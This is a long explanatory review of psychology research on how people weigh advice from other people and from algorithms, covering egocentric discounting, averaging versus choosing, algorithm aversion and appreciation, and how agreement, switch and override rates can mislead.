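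Yaniv found that the thirty students who dated historical events gave advice a weight of 0.27. Their first estimates were off by about 56 years on average, and the advisors' estimates by about 50, so the students had no reason to favour their own. Yet 28 of them did. Yaniv also used the correct dates to calculate the best weight for each answer, and these weights averaged 0.44. He then worked out what would have happened if every student had given the advice 0.17 more weight on every question.

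The extra weight would have helped only slightly. Advice had already cut the average error from 56.2 years to 44.8. Adding 0.17 to each weight would have reduced the error of the more knowledgeable half of the students from 38.9 years to 37.8, and that of the other half from 50.7 to 48.1. This further gain was not statistically significant. Yaniv concluded that considering a second opinion at all matters more than giving it exactly the right weight.

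That conclusion holds when judge and advisor are about equally good. When the advisor is twice as accurate and their errors are independent, a judge who gives the advice a weight of 0.3 gets only 195 of the possible 320 points of variance reduction, or 61%. The loss from a wrong weight grows with the square of its distance from the best weight, so discounting advice does the most harm when the advice is best.

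### Averaging, choosing and weighting

People rarely know the numbers that the formula needs. Soll and Larrick, in *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, therefore compared the two strategies that people commonly use, averaging the estimates and choosing the one that seems better. In their PAR model, which strategy works best depends on the *probability* that the judge can tell who is more accurate, the size of the difference in *accuracy*, and the *redundancy* of the two estimates, meaning how far they share the same information and errors.

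The case with typical errors of 20 and 10 shows how the three interact. (The arithmetic uses squared errors, whereas Soll and Larrick use absolute ones, but the logic is the same.) If the errors are independent, averaging gives a mean squared error of 125. Choosing gives 100 if the judge correctly picks the advisor's estimate and 400 if she wrongly keeps her own, so she has to pick correctly more than about 92% of the time to beat averaging. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging gives 175, and she has to pick correctly only more than 75% of the time. Redundancy makes choosing more attractive because averaging cancels less error.

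Averaging two people's estimates works better than choosing one of them in most of the situations that Soll and Larrick considered. Choosing is better when one person is much more accurate and the judge can easily tell who it is, especially if both people share a bias. But in their four experiments, judges chose one estimate in nearly half of the cases and averaged in about a fifth. In most comparisons, judges who often averaged did better than judges who often chose.

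Judges in those experiments did something else in more than 30% of cases, usually leaning toward one estimate without adopting it. Bednarik and Schultze built a model to test whether this kind of weighting is sensible when the judge misjudges how accurate the advisor is. They start with the ratio of the advisor's error variance to the judge's, which is 0.25 if the advisor's typical error is 10 and the judge's is 20. The judge doesn't know the true ratio and acts on one that is too high or too low by some factor. If it is too high by a factor of 3, she believes the ratio is 0.75 and overestimates her accuracy relative to the advisor's.

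| Factor by which the judge overrates herself | Weight she gives the advice | Variance if she weights | Variance if she averages | Variance if she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no mistake) | 0.80 | 80 | 125 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 106 | 125 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 143 | 125 | 400 |

With a factor of 3, the judge still recognises that the advisor is better but underestimates by how much. Choosing works slightly better than weighting because it ignores the size of the difference. With a factor of 5, she believes she is the better one. If she chooses, she keeps her own estimate, which has four times the variance of the advice. Weighting does less harm because she still moves 44% of the way towards the advice.

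Bednarik and Schultze found that weighting usually beats choosing across the whole range of such mistakes. It also beats averaging if the two people differ at least moderately in accuracy and the judge has a rough idea of the difference. If the difference is small or hard to detect, averaging is safer. Even a judge who always knows who is more accurate should average instead of choosing unless one person's error variance is more than three times the other's, which makes that person's typical error about 1.7 times as large.

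Their model assumes independent errors, so it leaves out another mistake a judge can make. In the case with a correlation of 0.5, a judge who knows both accuracies exactly but thinks the errors are independent gives the advice a weight of 0.8. Her final estimate then has a variance of 112, compared with 100 if she had adopted the advice completely. To choose the best weight, she would also need to know how strongly her errors correlate with the advisor's.

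### Shared errors on a game show

Løhre and Halkjelsvik studied advice-taking on a Norwegian game show, a rare setting with large sums at stake. Contestants could win up to 100,000 kroner (roughly $10,000), and the pot in the final round averaged about a month's median salary. The contestants' average WOA was 0.58, significantly above 0.5, so on average they gave advice more weight than their own estimates.

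The high stakes are one possible explanation. Contestants could ask each of three sources for advice once, and they mostly saved these chances for the end. In the four seasons with eight rounds, no contestants asked for advice in the first round, while about 85% asked in each of the last two. Contestants' first estimates were about equally accurate early and late, so the questions did not get harder. People seem to have valued the advice most when the most money depended on it. But the size of the final pot did not predict how much weight they gave the advice (the correlation was 0.001 among 39 contestants, too few to rule out a moderate relationship).

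The show differed from the laboratory in other ways. Contestants answered on national television, where ignoring a friend or a celebrity in the studio might have looked rude. Their advisors usually explained their estimates. The questions were odd enough that no one could claim much expertise, and Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite two experiments in which WOA was about 0.4 on an easy task and just over 0.5 on a hard one. The study cannot separate these explanations.

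The extra weight on advice barely improved the contestants' accuracy. Løhre and Halkjelsvik expressed each error as a share of the answer scale and compared the contestants' final answers with three simple strategies. The average error was 22% for the final answers, 22% for always ignoring the advice, 22% for always adopting it and 21% for always averaging.

Averaging helped so little because contestants and advisors usually erred in the same direction, and such errors don't cancel out. Two independent, unbiased guesses fall on opposite sides of the true value about half the time, but on the show this happened in only 30 of 147 cases.

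The best weight also depends on the contestants' goal, which was to be closer to the answer than the average of all the viewers who played along. A smaller error did not always help them win. The average estimate from a contestant's hometown was often the same as the national average, so adopting it often produced a tie. Contestants won 58 of the rounds with advice. They would have won 59 by ignoring the advice, 54 by adopting it and 61 by averaging it with their own estimate. These differences are too small to favour any strategy.

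The number of advisors is a poor guide to how much weight their average deserves unless their errors are independent. If n advisors each make independent errors of the same size as the judge's, she should give their average a weight of n / (n + 1), which is 0.8 for four advisors and close to 1 for the hundreds or thousands of people behind a hometown average. Løhre and Halkjelsvik point out that, by this standard, contestants gave hometown advice far too little weight. But the hometown averages were no more accurate than the contestants' own first estimates, and averaging can't remove a mistake that most of the group makes.

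### Why do people discount advice?

Favouring one's own opinion counts as egocentric discounting only if that opinion's accuracy doesn't justify the extra weight. By that test, Yaniv's experiment is a clear example, because the students were no more accurate than their advisors, but the game show is not.

Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the advisor's. If so, people who know more should discount advice more, since they have more reasons to draw on. In the experiment, the more knowledgeable students gave the advice a weight of 0.20, and the others 0.33. In a later experiment by Yaniv, judges gave more weight to advice that pointed toward the correct date than to advice that pointed away from it, although no one had told them the date. They apparently checked the advice against what they remembered.

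Hütter and Ache (2016), in *Seeking advice*, extended this idea by letting people request more advice. Participants estimated the calories in various dishes, saw one other person's estimate, and could then ask for as many more as they liked. They requested more when the first estimate was far from their own, as one would expect if they were trying to find out who was wrong. But they still strongly favored their own estimates. In the two experiments with this option, they gave the advice average weights of only 0.14 to 0.40 after seeing between seven and eleven estimates, about 0.4 to 0.7 lower than if they had counted everyone equally, themselves included.

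Experiments that change the labels, reviewed in Jaquiery's thesis chapter *Context of advice*, provide a more direct challenge. Trouche and colleagues (2018) secretly swapped the two estimates, so participants saw the advisor's estimate labelled as their own and their own as advice. Participants favoured whichever number was labelled as their own. Remembered reasons don't easily explain this, because they should still have supported the original estimate. Harvey and Harries (2004) had earlier found a similar result, which also counts against the idea that people stay close to the first number they thought of.

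The swap leaves room for at least one version of Yaniv's explanation. Someone who sees a figure labelled as her own may assume she had good reasons for it, even if she can't recall them. But this is a belief about herself, which makes the explanation similar to another one, that people think their judgment is better than other people's. In experiments, people who were made to feel powerful or angry became more confident and took less advice. Anxiety had the opposite effect.

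People can be sensitive to their own knowledge and still have a self-serving bias, although Yaniv rejected the idea of such a bias because his students showed this sensitivity. If errors are independent and unbiased, and average errors are a fair guide to the standard deviations, the best weights for advice in his first experiment were roughly 0.47 for the more knowledgeable students and 0.64 for the others. The actual weights were 0.20 and 0.33. If both groups had overrated themselves by a factor of 3.5, in the sense of Bednarik and Schultze's model, they would have given the advice weights of 0.20 and 0.34. A constant bias in their own favour could therefore produce both the low weights and the difference between the groups. Two averages cannot prove this, particularly since many people choose one estimate or the other instead of weighting them.

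Soll and Mannes tested more directly whether people discount advice because they think their own judgment is better. They asked judges how accurate they thought they and their advisors were. Trouche and colleagues note that the judges gave advice less weight than even these assessments implied, so overconfidence probably explains some of the discounting, but not all of it.

Yaniv and Kleinberger's work on reputation suggests another cause. They argued that people give more weight to the harm from an average advisor's occasional bad advice than to the benefit of his good advice, so they treat average advisors much like bad ones. The meta-analysis found similar weights for low-quality and neutral advisors, which fits this account but also fits a simpler one, that participants assume an unknown fellow student knows little. Experience with a particular advisor cannot explain the discounting in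 Yaniv's first experiment, because the students got a new advisor on every question and never learned the correct answers.

People also give some advice too much weight. In experiments by Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017), judges moved toward advice even when they knew it came from a random number generator, and gave it about as much weight as advice from people with no claim to expertise. The best weight for a random number is 0, so a preference for one's own opinion can explain at most part of how people weigh advice. People may give a little weight to whatever advice they see, which is too much when the advice is useless and too little when it is good.

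### Is discounting sensible outside the laboratory?

Jaquiery defends discounting advice as a reasonable habit that people bring into the laboratory. In everyday life, a colleague who discourages someone from applying for a promotion may want the job herself. Even well-meaning advisors often put less thought into a question than the person who must live with the answer, and people misunderstand each other. People don't face these risks when they rely on their own opinions. Trouche and colleagues similarly suggest that discounting evolved as protection against advisors with other interests.

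The argument is compatible with the formula for the best weight because it changes only the formula's inputs. Suppose a judge typically misses by 10. Nine out of ten advisors also miss by 10, but one in ten is careless or hostile and typically misses by 40. If she can't tell which is which, the advice has an average variance of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,600 = 250. Her best weight is then 100 / 350, or about 0.29, which is similar to the weights experimenters often observe, even though most advisors are as good as she is.

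In *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, Jaquiery tested whether people give less weight to advice from someone who might mislead them. Participants dated historical events by placing an 11-year marker on a timeline. They then saw an advisor's marker, rated the advice as honest, possibly deceptive or deceptive, and answered again. The instructions said that one advisor would give the best advice possible and that another might sometimes mislead them, but a computer generated both advisors' advice in the same way. Fifteen participants rated some advice from each advisor as honest. They gave that advice a weight of 0.67 when it came from the advisor they expected to be honest, and 0.48 when it came from the other one.

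In a second experiment, participants saw a different advisor on each question, from either a trustworthy group or a group in which some members might mislead. Among 43 participants, advice rated honest had a weight of 0.55 when it came from the trustworthy group and 0.44 when it came from the other, though this difference is less certain. In both experiments, people were more likely to suspect deception when the advice was far from their own estimate. A wary judge who accepts plausible advice and rejects the rest can do better than one who gives all advice the same low weight.

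This flexibility also creates a difficulty for the defence. If people discount advice less when they have reason to trust an advisor, an experimenter who gives them honest advice from equally competent people might expect their weights to move toward 0.5. Jaquiery acknowledges that the experiments show people responding to context and do not establish a universal tendency to discount. Participants may never fully believe the experimenter, but then their weights reflect their trust in experimenters as much as their use of advice.

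Jaquiery's first experiment also shows why 0.5 is a poor boundary between giving advice too little weight and too much. Participants' first estimates missed by about 19 years on average, and the advice by about 8. If the errors were independent and unbiased, the best weight would have been around 0.85. The weight of 0.67 for the trusted advisor was therefore probably too low, even though it was well above the laboratory average.

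People also give their own opinion about the same weight whether they combine it with one other estimate or with several, which Jaquiery concedes is much harder to defend. Wariness can justify giving little weight to one stranger's opinion, but several strangers who independently agree are much less likely to all be careless or dishonest.

The meta-analytic average weight of 0.39 may be too low for many of the experiments in the pool, but the average alone is not enough to show this. If a judge typically misses by 20, an advisor typically misses by 25, and their errors are independent, 0.39 is the best weight. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the best weight would be 0, and any movement toward the advice would make the judge less accurate on average. If the advisor typically missed by only 10 and the errors were independent, the best weight would be 0.8, about twice the average.

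Whether a weight of advice is too high or too low depends on how accurate the judge and the advisor are and how far their errors coincide. An experimenter can set these in advance when designing the task. A manager who wants to know whether her staff listen enough to a colleague or a computer system would need the staff's unaided answers, the advice and the correct answers for the same set of cases.

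## Do people take less advice from algorithms than from people?

Experiments have produced opposite results. In some, people turned down an algorithm's forecasts in favour of less accurate human ones, which psychologists call *algorithm aversion*. In others, people moved further toward advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person, which is called *algorithm appreciation*. An algorithm here is any fixed procedure for turning data into an estimate, from a simple average to an AI system. The best-known experiments used simple ones.

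The complaint that people ignore good algorithms is old. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies and concluded that statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success and parole violations better than human judges did. A later meta-analysis of 136 studies on health and behaviour found that algorithms were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts often relied on their own judgment anyway, and for decades most explanations for this were based on anecdotes.

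### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. In the first of its five studies, 361 participants played the role of a business school admissions officer. They used information such as test scores and interview quality to predict how well real past students had done, as a percentile among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

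The experimenters randomly divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions and learned the true result after each. Another watched the model make 15 predictions and learned the results. A third did both, seeing their own prediction, the model's and the true result for each student. The last group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would count for all ten of a new set of students, with a dollar for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the true result.

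Participants who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it. Seeing their own mistakes did not discourage them as much from betting on themselves. The effect appeared again in two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 participants, in which people ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers. It also appeared when 354 people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, rather than between the model's and their own.

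Human predictions had 15–29% more error than the model's in the business-school task and 90–97% more in the airline task. Of the 741 participants who saw both forecasting records, 610 saw the model do better. Even these 610 chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in the smaller airline study the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

In the larger airline study, the experimenters also asked how many of the 50 states each forecaster would rank exactly right.

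| Forecaster | Expected, with no practice | Expected, after seeing both | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 30.4 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| The participant | 16.7 | 8.6 | 2.2 |

People who lost confidence in the model came to judge it more accurately, because they had at first expected five times as many perfect answers as it could give. Afterwards they still overrated both the model and themselves. Those who had seen the model's record and their own thought that the model would miss by about 6.5 ranks on average and that they themselves would miss by about 8.3. Most of them seem to have known that the model was more accurate, yet as a group they bet on it less often than people who had seen neither record.

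It is harder to call every such choice a mistake in the business-school task. The reported sample sizes imply that 29 of the 90 participants who saw both records did not see the model do better, so the 15 students they had assessed gave them some reason to trust their own predictions. Choosing their own predictions also lost participants little money, since they would have earned $1.38 on average that way and $1.78 with the model.

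### A little control

In those studies, participants had to hand over every decision or none. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) relaxed that condition in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. They asked 288 participants to predict 20 high-school students' percentiles on a maths test, and told them that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They did not tell participants how far off their own predictions would be.

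When participants had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 predictions, 73% did. Participants who had either option also made smaller errors and earned more, because more of them used the model.

The size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected how many people chose the model. In a second study, with 816 online participants, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its predictions, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% by up to 5 and 68% by up to 2. Participants didn't use the whole allowance. Those who could move the predictions by 2 percentiles moved them by 1.3 on average.

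A third study tested whether this willingness lasts after people get feedback. Participants made ten predictions using an assigned method, learned how well they had done, and chose a method for ten more. Those who had been allowed to modify the model were more satisfied, more likely to think the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose to use it again.

In a supplementary study, people also preferred a past participant's forecasts when they could modify them. The wish for some control over the result is therefore not specific to algorithms, and may be how people respond to any forecaster they expect to be wrong sometimes. The rise from 32% to 76% also shows that a choice rate depends heavily on the terms of the offer. Someone who refuses to let the model make all 20 decisions may still want its help with most of them.

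### The same number with a different label

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured advice-taking with WOA instead of a choice. In their first experiment, 202 participants guessed the weight of a 164-pound man from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds and guessed again. Some read that the advice was the average of earlier participants' estimates, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from those estimates. Both descriptions were true, since an average is a simple algorithm.

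Participants moved their estimates 45% of the way to the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from people. The same pattern held in four other comparisons.

| What participants estimated | Who the human advisor was | WOA, human label | WOA, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | Average of earlier participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Songs' places in next week's chart | Combined forecast of 275 participants | 0.21 | 0.37 |
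| How attractive one stranger would find another | 48 people | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| A man's weight, second experiment | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| A person's age | One participant chosen at random | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The advice was identical under both labels in the first four rows. In the last row it could differ, because the algorithm drew on 314 people's estimates and the human advisor was one of those people.

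In the first three rows, the "human" advice was the average of a crowd, which usually deserves far more weight than one person's guess. Participants gave it no more weight than a single participant's advice received in the last two rows. Some of the algorithm appreciation may therefore come from people undervaluing averages. They may assume that an "algorithm" combines estimates in a sophisticated way, but see "the average of 48 people" as a rough opinion.

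Specialists did not expect these results. Logg and colleagues showed the romantic-attraction materials to 119 researchers in the field, explained how WOA works, and offered a chance of a $100 bonus for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers predicted that participants would give human advice 0.14 more weight than algorithmic advice. Participants instead gave more weight to the algorithmic advice, by almost as much.

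Logg and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), whose participants mostly preferred the model or were indifferent until they saw it perform. Nobody in Logg's experiments saw the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that others often cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, which it never claimed to show.

### Whose judgment is the alternative?

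Logg and colleagues also repeated the airline task without practice rounds and varied the human alternative. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% of people tied their bonus to the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own estimate. Confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both cases (3.80 and 3.72 on a five-point scale), but people were more confident in themselves (2.86) than in a fellow participant (2.53).

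Part of what looks like distrust of algorithms is people's ordinary preference for their own opinion, which also leads them to discount advice from humans. An experiment that compares the algorithm only with the participant cannot separate that preference from distrust of algorithms. In studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, more people bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger than when it was themselves, though this comparison is between separate studies.

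In some studies, the human adviser is an expert. In an earlier experiment by Promberger and Baron, people imagining themselves as patients were more likely to follow a recommendation for an operation from a doctor than from a computer. Önkal and colleagues found in 2009 that people gave forecasts more weight when the source was a human expert than when it was a statistical method. People expect an expert to know more than "another participant", so a preference for the doctor may reflect the doctor's training more than any feeling about computers.

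### Choosing, preferring and weighting

Algorithm aversion also includes preferring one's own judgment to an equally good algorithm's. One judge can show both algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation, so the two are not opposites.

The same beliefs can make a judge count as averse to algorithms on one measure and as appreciating them on another. Suppose she believes that she typically misses by 20, an algorithm by 22 and another participant by 30, all with independent errors. If she must choose between her own estimate and the algorithm's, she keeps her own, and she counts as averse if the algorithm is in fact as good as she is. If the experimenter instead shows her advice and measures WOA, the formula for the best weight gives 400 / 884, or 0.45, for the algorithm and 400 / 1,300, or 0.31, for the other participant, so she counts as appreciating algorithms.

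A choice can also make a small change of mind look large. If the judge first thought the algorithm missed by 19 and raised this to 22 after seeing it err, she would switch from choosing the algorithm to choosing herself, but her best weight on its advice would fall only from 0.53 to 0.45.

Studies also conflict on how feedback changes people's preference between algorithms and humans. When people predict an outcome from several facts, as in the business-school task, they tend to prefer algorithms before they get feedback on the results and humans afterwards. Experiments in which people extend a series of past values, such as monthly sales, have found the reverse. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, point out that studies of the first type asked people to choose a forecaster, while studies of the second type gave them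 advice and measured how far they moved. The conflicting results may therefore come from the method rather than the task, and Harvey and De Baets designed their experiments to test this.

Some studies only ask people which advisor they prefer, without measuring their choices or the weight they give to advice. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, asked about preferences and also recorded what people did with the advice. Participants forecast geopolitical events. They said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, and in a second study they preferred a combination of both on either subject. None of these preferences affected how persuasive the advice was. Participants responded mainly to how far the advice was from their own forecast and how confident the advisor was relative to them.

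If most people in a survey say they would rather hear from a human, that is weak evidence that they will discount a computer's advice. It is better evidence of which product or service they would pick, because stated preferences matter more when people choose an advisor than when they already have the advice.

### Which tasks, and what the pooled studies show

Other researchers attribute the mixed results to the type of task. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite evidence that people prefer not to use algorithms for medical decisions and hesitate to use them for tasks that seem subjective. Selecting candidates may be another such case. In *Algorithms in selection decisions*, Rabinovitch, Budescu and Bereby Meyer ran five online studies with 1,077 participants in which irrelevant attributes distorted the scores on a selection test. Without help, participants did not correct for this, so they stood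 to gain from advice, but the paper's subtitle describes the algorithms as "effective, but unappreciated".

*AI aversion or appreciation?*, a 2025 meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, proposes that such differences depend on whether people think the AI is more capable than a human at the task and whether they think the task requires attention to the individual. According to co-author Jackson Lu, people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable and individual attention is unnecessary, and otherwise they prefer a human.

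According to MIT Sloan, the researchers pooled more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. Coders rated how capable AI seemed in each context and how much the task needed personalization. In line with the theory, people tended to prefer AI for tasks such as predicting a product's sales or dating a painting, and humans where AI seemed less competent.

The ratings came from coders, not the original participants, so they show how the tasks look to an outsider. The studies also differ in many ways besides capability and personalization, and there are exceptions to the pattern. For example, predicting whether a particular woman would enjoy dinner with a particular man seems to need personalization as much as any task, yet Logg's participants gave more weight to the advice labelled as coming from an algorithm. Perhaps people think differently about a number they can partly use than about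 handing over the decision. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* lists whether outcomes were behavioural or attitudinal among the features tested, so the pool contains both.

In a second meta-analysis, from marketing, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 effects from 76,142 participants over two decades of experiments on how consumers respond to AI. The average effect was d = −0.21, so responses to AI were about a fifth of a standard deviation less favourable than responses to the alternative. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person responding to AI would be more favourable than one responding to the alternative about 44% of the time, so the two groups largely overlap. By contrast, the effect in Logg's first experiment was d = 0.42 in the algorithm's favour.

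Zehnle and colleagues found that the effect varied with the domain and with what researchers called the AI. They describe resistance to AI as changing rapidly and often an artifact of how researchers study it. The average also covers many experiments from before most people had used a chatbot, so it is a poor guide to how people will treat new systems. *From Tools to Agents*, a third meta-analysis, combines 287 effects from more than 119,000 people and likewise treats an AI's capability as one of the main influences on whether people accept it.

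These results support neither a general aversion to algorithms nor a general appreciation of them. When lay people estimate a quantity and have not seen either advisor fail, labelling the advice as an algorithm's rather than a person's has tended to raise the weight of advice by 0.10 to 0.16. People are more likely to turn to a human when they must give up a decision entirely, have seen the algorithm make a mistake, or regard the matter as personal. Attitudes to AI as a consumer product have been slightly negative on average.

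There is less evidence on advice from current AI systems. In the 2026 forecasting experiment with city managers, the average weights on AI and human advice did not clearly differ. But the advice was scripted, so the result is about how people respond to the labels "AI" and "expert". People who use a real language model can also judge its answers, and after the first few answers they may think little about the label.

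### When is either one a mistake?

A judge is right to give more weight to the more accurate advisor, whether or not that advisor is an algorithm. In Logg's first experiment, the average weight on advice was 0.30 when it was labelled as coming from a person and 0.45 when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. Suppose a judge's own estimates are typically off by 20 and her errors are independent of the advisor's. At either weight, the variance of her final error then depends on how accurate the advice is.

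| Typical error of the advice | Best weight | Variance at a weight of 0.30 | Variance at a weight of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 205 | 141 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 232 | 202 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 340 | 445 |

With accurate advice, the extra weight reduces her error variance by almost a third. With poor advice, it raises her error variance above 400, the variance of her own estimate, so she would have done better to ignore the advice. Her behaviour is the same in every row. The extra weight improved accuracy in the photograph experiment because the advice was one pound from the truth. Had the advice been 210 pounds, the same extra weight would have reduced accuracy.

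Daschner and Obermaier note in *Do We Use Relatively Bad (Algorithmic) Advice?* that research on persuading people to use algorithms has largely ignored the danger that people will follow an algorithm that is worse than their own judgment. This can't happen in many of the experiments, because the experimenters build or choose an algorithm that beats the participants. Whatever makes people follow it therefore counts as an improvement.

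People can show algorithm appreciation, giving an algorithm more weight than a person, and still give it too little. In the age-estimation experiment, participants gave the algorithm a weight of 0.34 and the single person 0.24. If errors are independent, the best weights are close to 1 for the algorithm, whose advice was an average of 314 estimates, and 0.5 for one other participant. Participants therefore fell short of the best weight by about 0.66 for the algorithm and 0.26 for the person.

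Experts are the usual example of people who lose accuracy by ignoring algorithms. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 US national security professionals, who made forecasts more often in their jobs. Both groups estimated a person's weight from a photograph and the probability of three events. The lay participants gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's, while the professionals heavily discounted advice from either source, which shows a general reluctance to take advice rather than an aversion to algorithms. The two groups were about equally accurate after advice labelled as human, but the lay participants were more accurate after advice labelled as an algorithm's.

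That conclusion about the professionals is based on three events. Logg and colleagues used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. The advice scored 0.42 on whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. It scored 1.55 on whether a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016, because it put the chance at 12% and the sanctions came on 29 December. On that question, anyone who ignored the advice and guessed 50% did far better.

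On the third question, whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, the advice was a 20% chance, which scored 0.08 because Tesla delivered 76,230. If Tesla had delivered about 3,800 more, the same advice would have scored 1.28, and the professionals who discounted it might have scored better.

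## What do agreement, switch and override rates measure?

The weight of advice works only when judges give numerical estimates. For yes-or-no decisions, researchers and offices count cases instead. In each of the ten invented cases below, a grants officer first decides whether an applicant qualifies, then sees a computer system's recommendation, and then makes her final decision.

| Case | Initial judgment | Advice | Final decision |
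|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | No | No |
| 6 | No | No | No |
| 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | No | Yes | No |
| 10 | Yes | No | Yes |

The officer and the system had the same answer on cases 1 to 7 before she saw its recommendation. She gave up her own answer on case 8 and kept it on cases 9 and 10. This gives the following rates.

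| Rate | Cases counted | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the advice | All cases | 8/10 = 80% |
| Override rate | Final decisions that depart from the advice | All cases | 2/10 = 20% |
| Switch rate, initial disagreements | Initial judgments dropped for the advice | Cases where the initial judgment differed from the advice | 1/3 = 33% |
| Switch rate, all cases | Initial judgments dropped for the advice | All cases | 1/10 = 10% |

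The two switch rates describe the same behaviour but have different denominators, so a reader has to know which one a study reports. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) and *Adjust for Trust* (2025) divide by the number of initial disagreements. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes the switch rate as a percentage of decisions, without limiting it to disagreements. The switch rates below are shares of initial disagreements.

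### Agreement without any advice

A judge and an advisor can often agree even if the judge never sees the advice. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, the advisor is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. Because there are only two possible answers, they also agree when both are wrong, so they agree in 74% of cases. If every disagreement were logged as an override, the override rate would be 26%, even though the judge had never seen the advice.

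Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, give the general formula for the overlap expected by chance, where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The formula assumes independent errors, but real errors often coincide. If all of the advisor's mistakes fall on cases that the judge also gets wrong, the judge and advisor are both right in 80% of cases and both wrong in 10%, so they agree in 90%. If their mistakes never coincide, they agree in 70%. With these accuracies, unaided agreement can be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

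Easy cases raise the agreement rate too. Suppose half of the cases are easy and both people always get them right, while on the harder half the judge is right 60% of the time and the advisor 80%. Their overall accuracies are still 80% and 90%. They agree on 0.48 + 0.08 = 56% of the hard cases, and so on 78% of all cases. An office with a larger share of easy cases will tend to have a higher agreement rate, whatever its staff think of the advice.

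When base rates are lopsided, two people can agree often without knowing anything about the cases. If 95% of applicants qualify, a judge and an advisor who each approve a random 95% without reading the files will agree in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of cases. Two people who read the files carefully and are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, will also agree in 90.5% of cases.

The agreement rate therefore mixes unaided agreement with the effect of the advice. If judges never abandon an answer that the advice supports, then

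agreement rate = unaided agreement + (1 − unaided agreement) × switch rate

For the grants officer, this gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.8. The agreement rate alone does not show how often a judge switches. A judge with a 90% agreement rate might match the advice unaided in 90% of cases and never switch, match it unaided in 74% and switch in about 62% of disagreements, or match it unaided in half and switch in 80% of disagreements.

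Researchers often try to remove chance agreement with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two people agree as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. It corrects for accuracy but does not isolate the influence of advice. In the example above, if the judge makes every mistake the advisor makes, kappa is (0.90 − 0.74) / 0.26, or about 0.62, even though she has seen no advice.

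Geirhos and colleagues found such overlap among people who had not advised one another. The participants saw altered pictures of everyday objects for a fifth of a second and sorted them into 16 categories. The pictures they got wrong overlapped well beyond chance. The overlap was even greater among image-recognition networks, but between networks and people it was close to chance in two of the three experiments with altered pictures. So a human advisor may agree with a judge more often than an equally accurate machine does, even before either gives advice. The networks date from 2020 or earlier, and newer systems may make more human-like mistakes.

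Kappa also depends on how readily each person says yes. In simulations, *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that a bias toward one answer changes kappa even when the underlying similarity between two decision-makers stays the same. If a manager tells staff to be stricter, kappa could change even if they use the advice in the same way.

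### Why initial disagreements matter

The officer's record on cases 1 to 7 would look the same whether she had studied the recommendation or ignored it. She could change her answer to the system's only in cases 8 to 10. For this reason, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) argue in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* that researchers cannot infer reliance when the initial judgment already matches the advice. *Why not both?* (2023) also treats switching as a stronger sign of reliance than agreement, but warns against reading either as a measure of trust.

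*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) measured agreement and switch rates in the same experiments. Online participants predicted whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. They made their own prediction, saw an AI model's, and chose between the two if they differed. If the predictions matched, the program recorded that answer as final, so these trials raised the agreement rate even though the participant had made no further choice.

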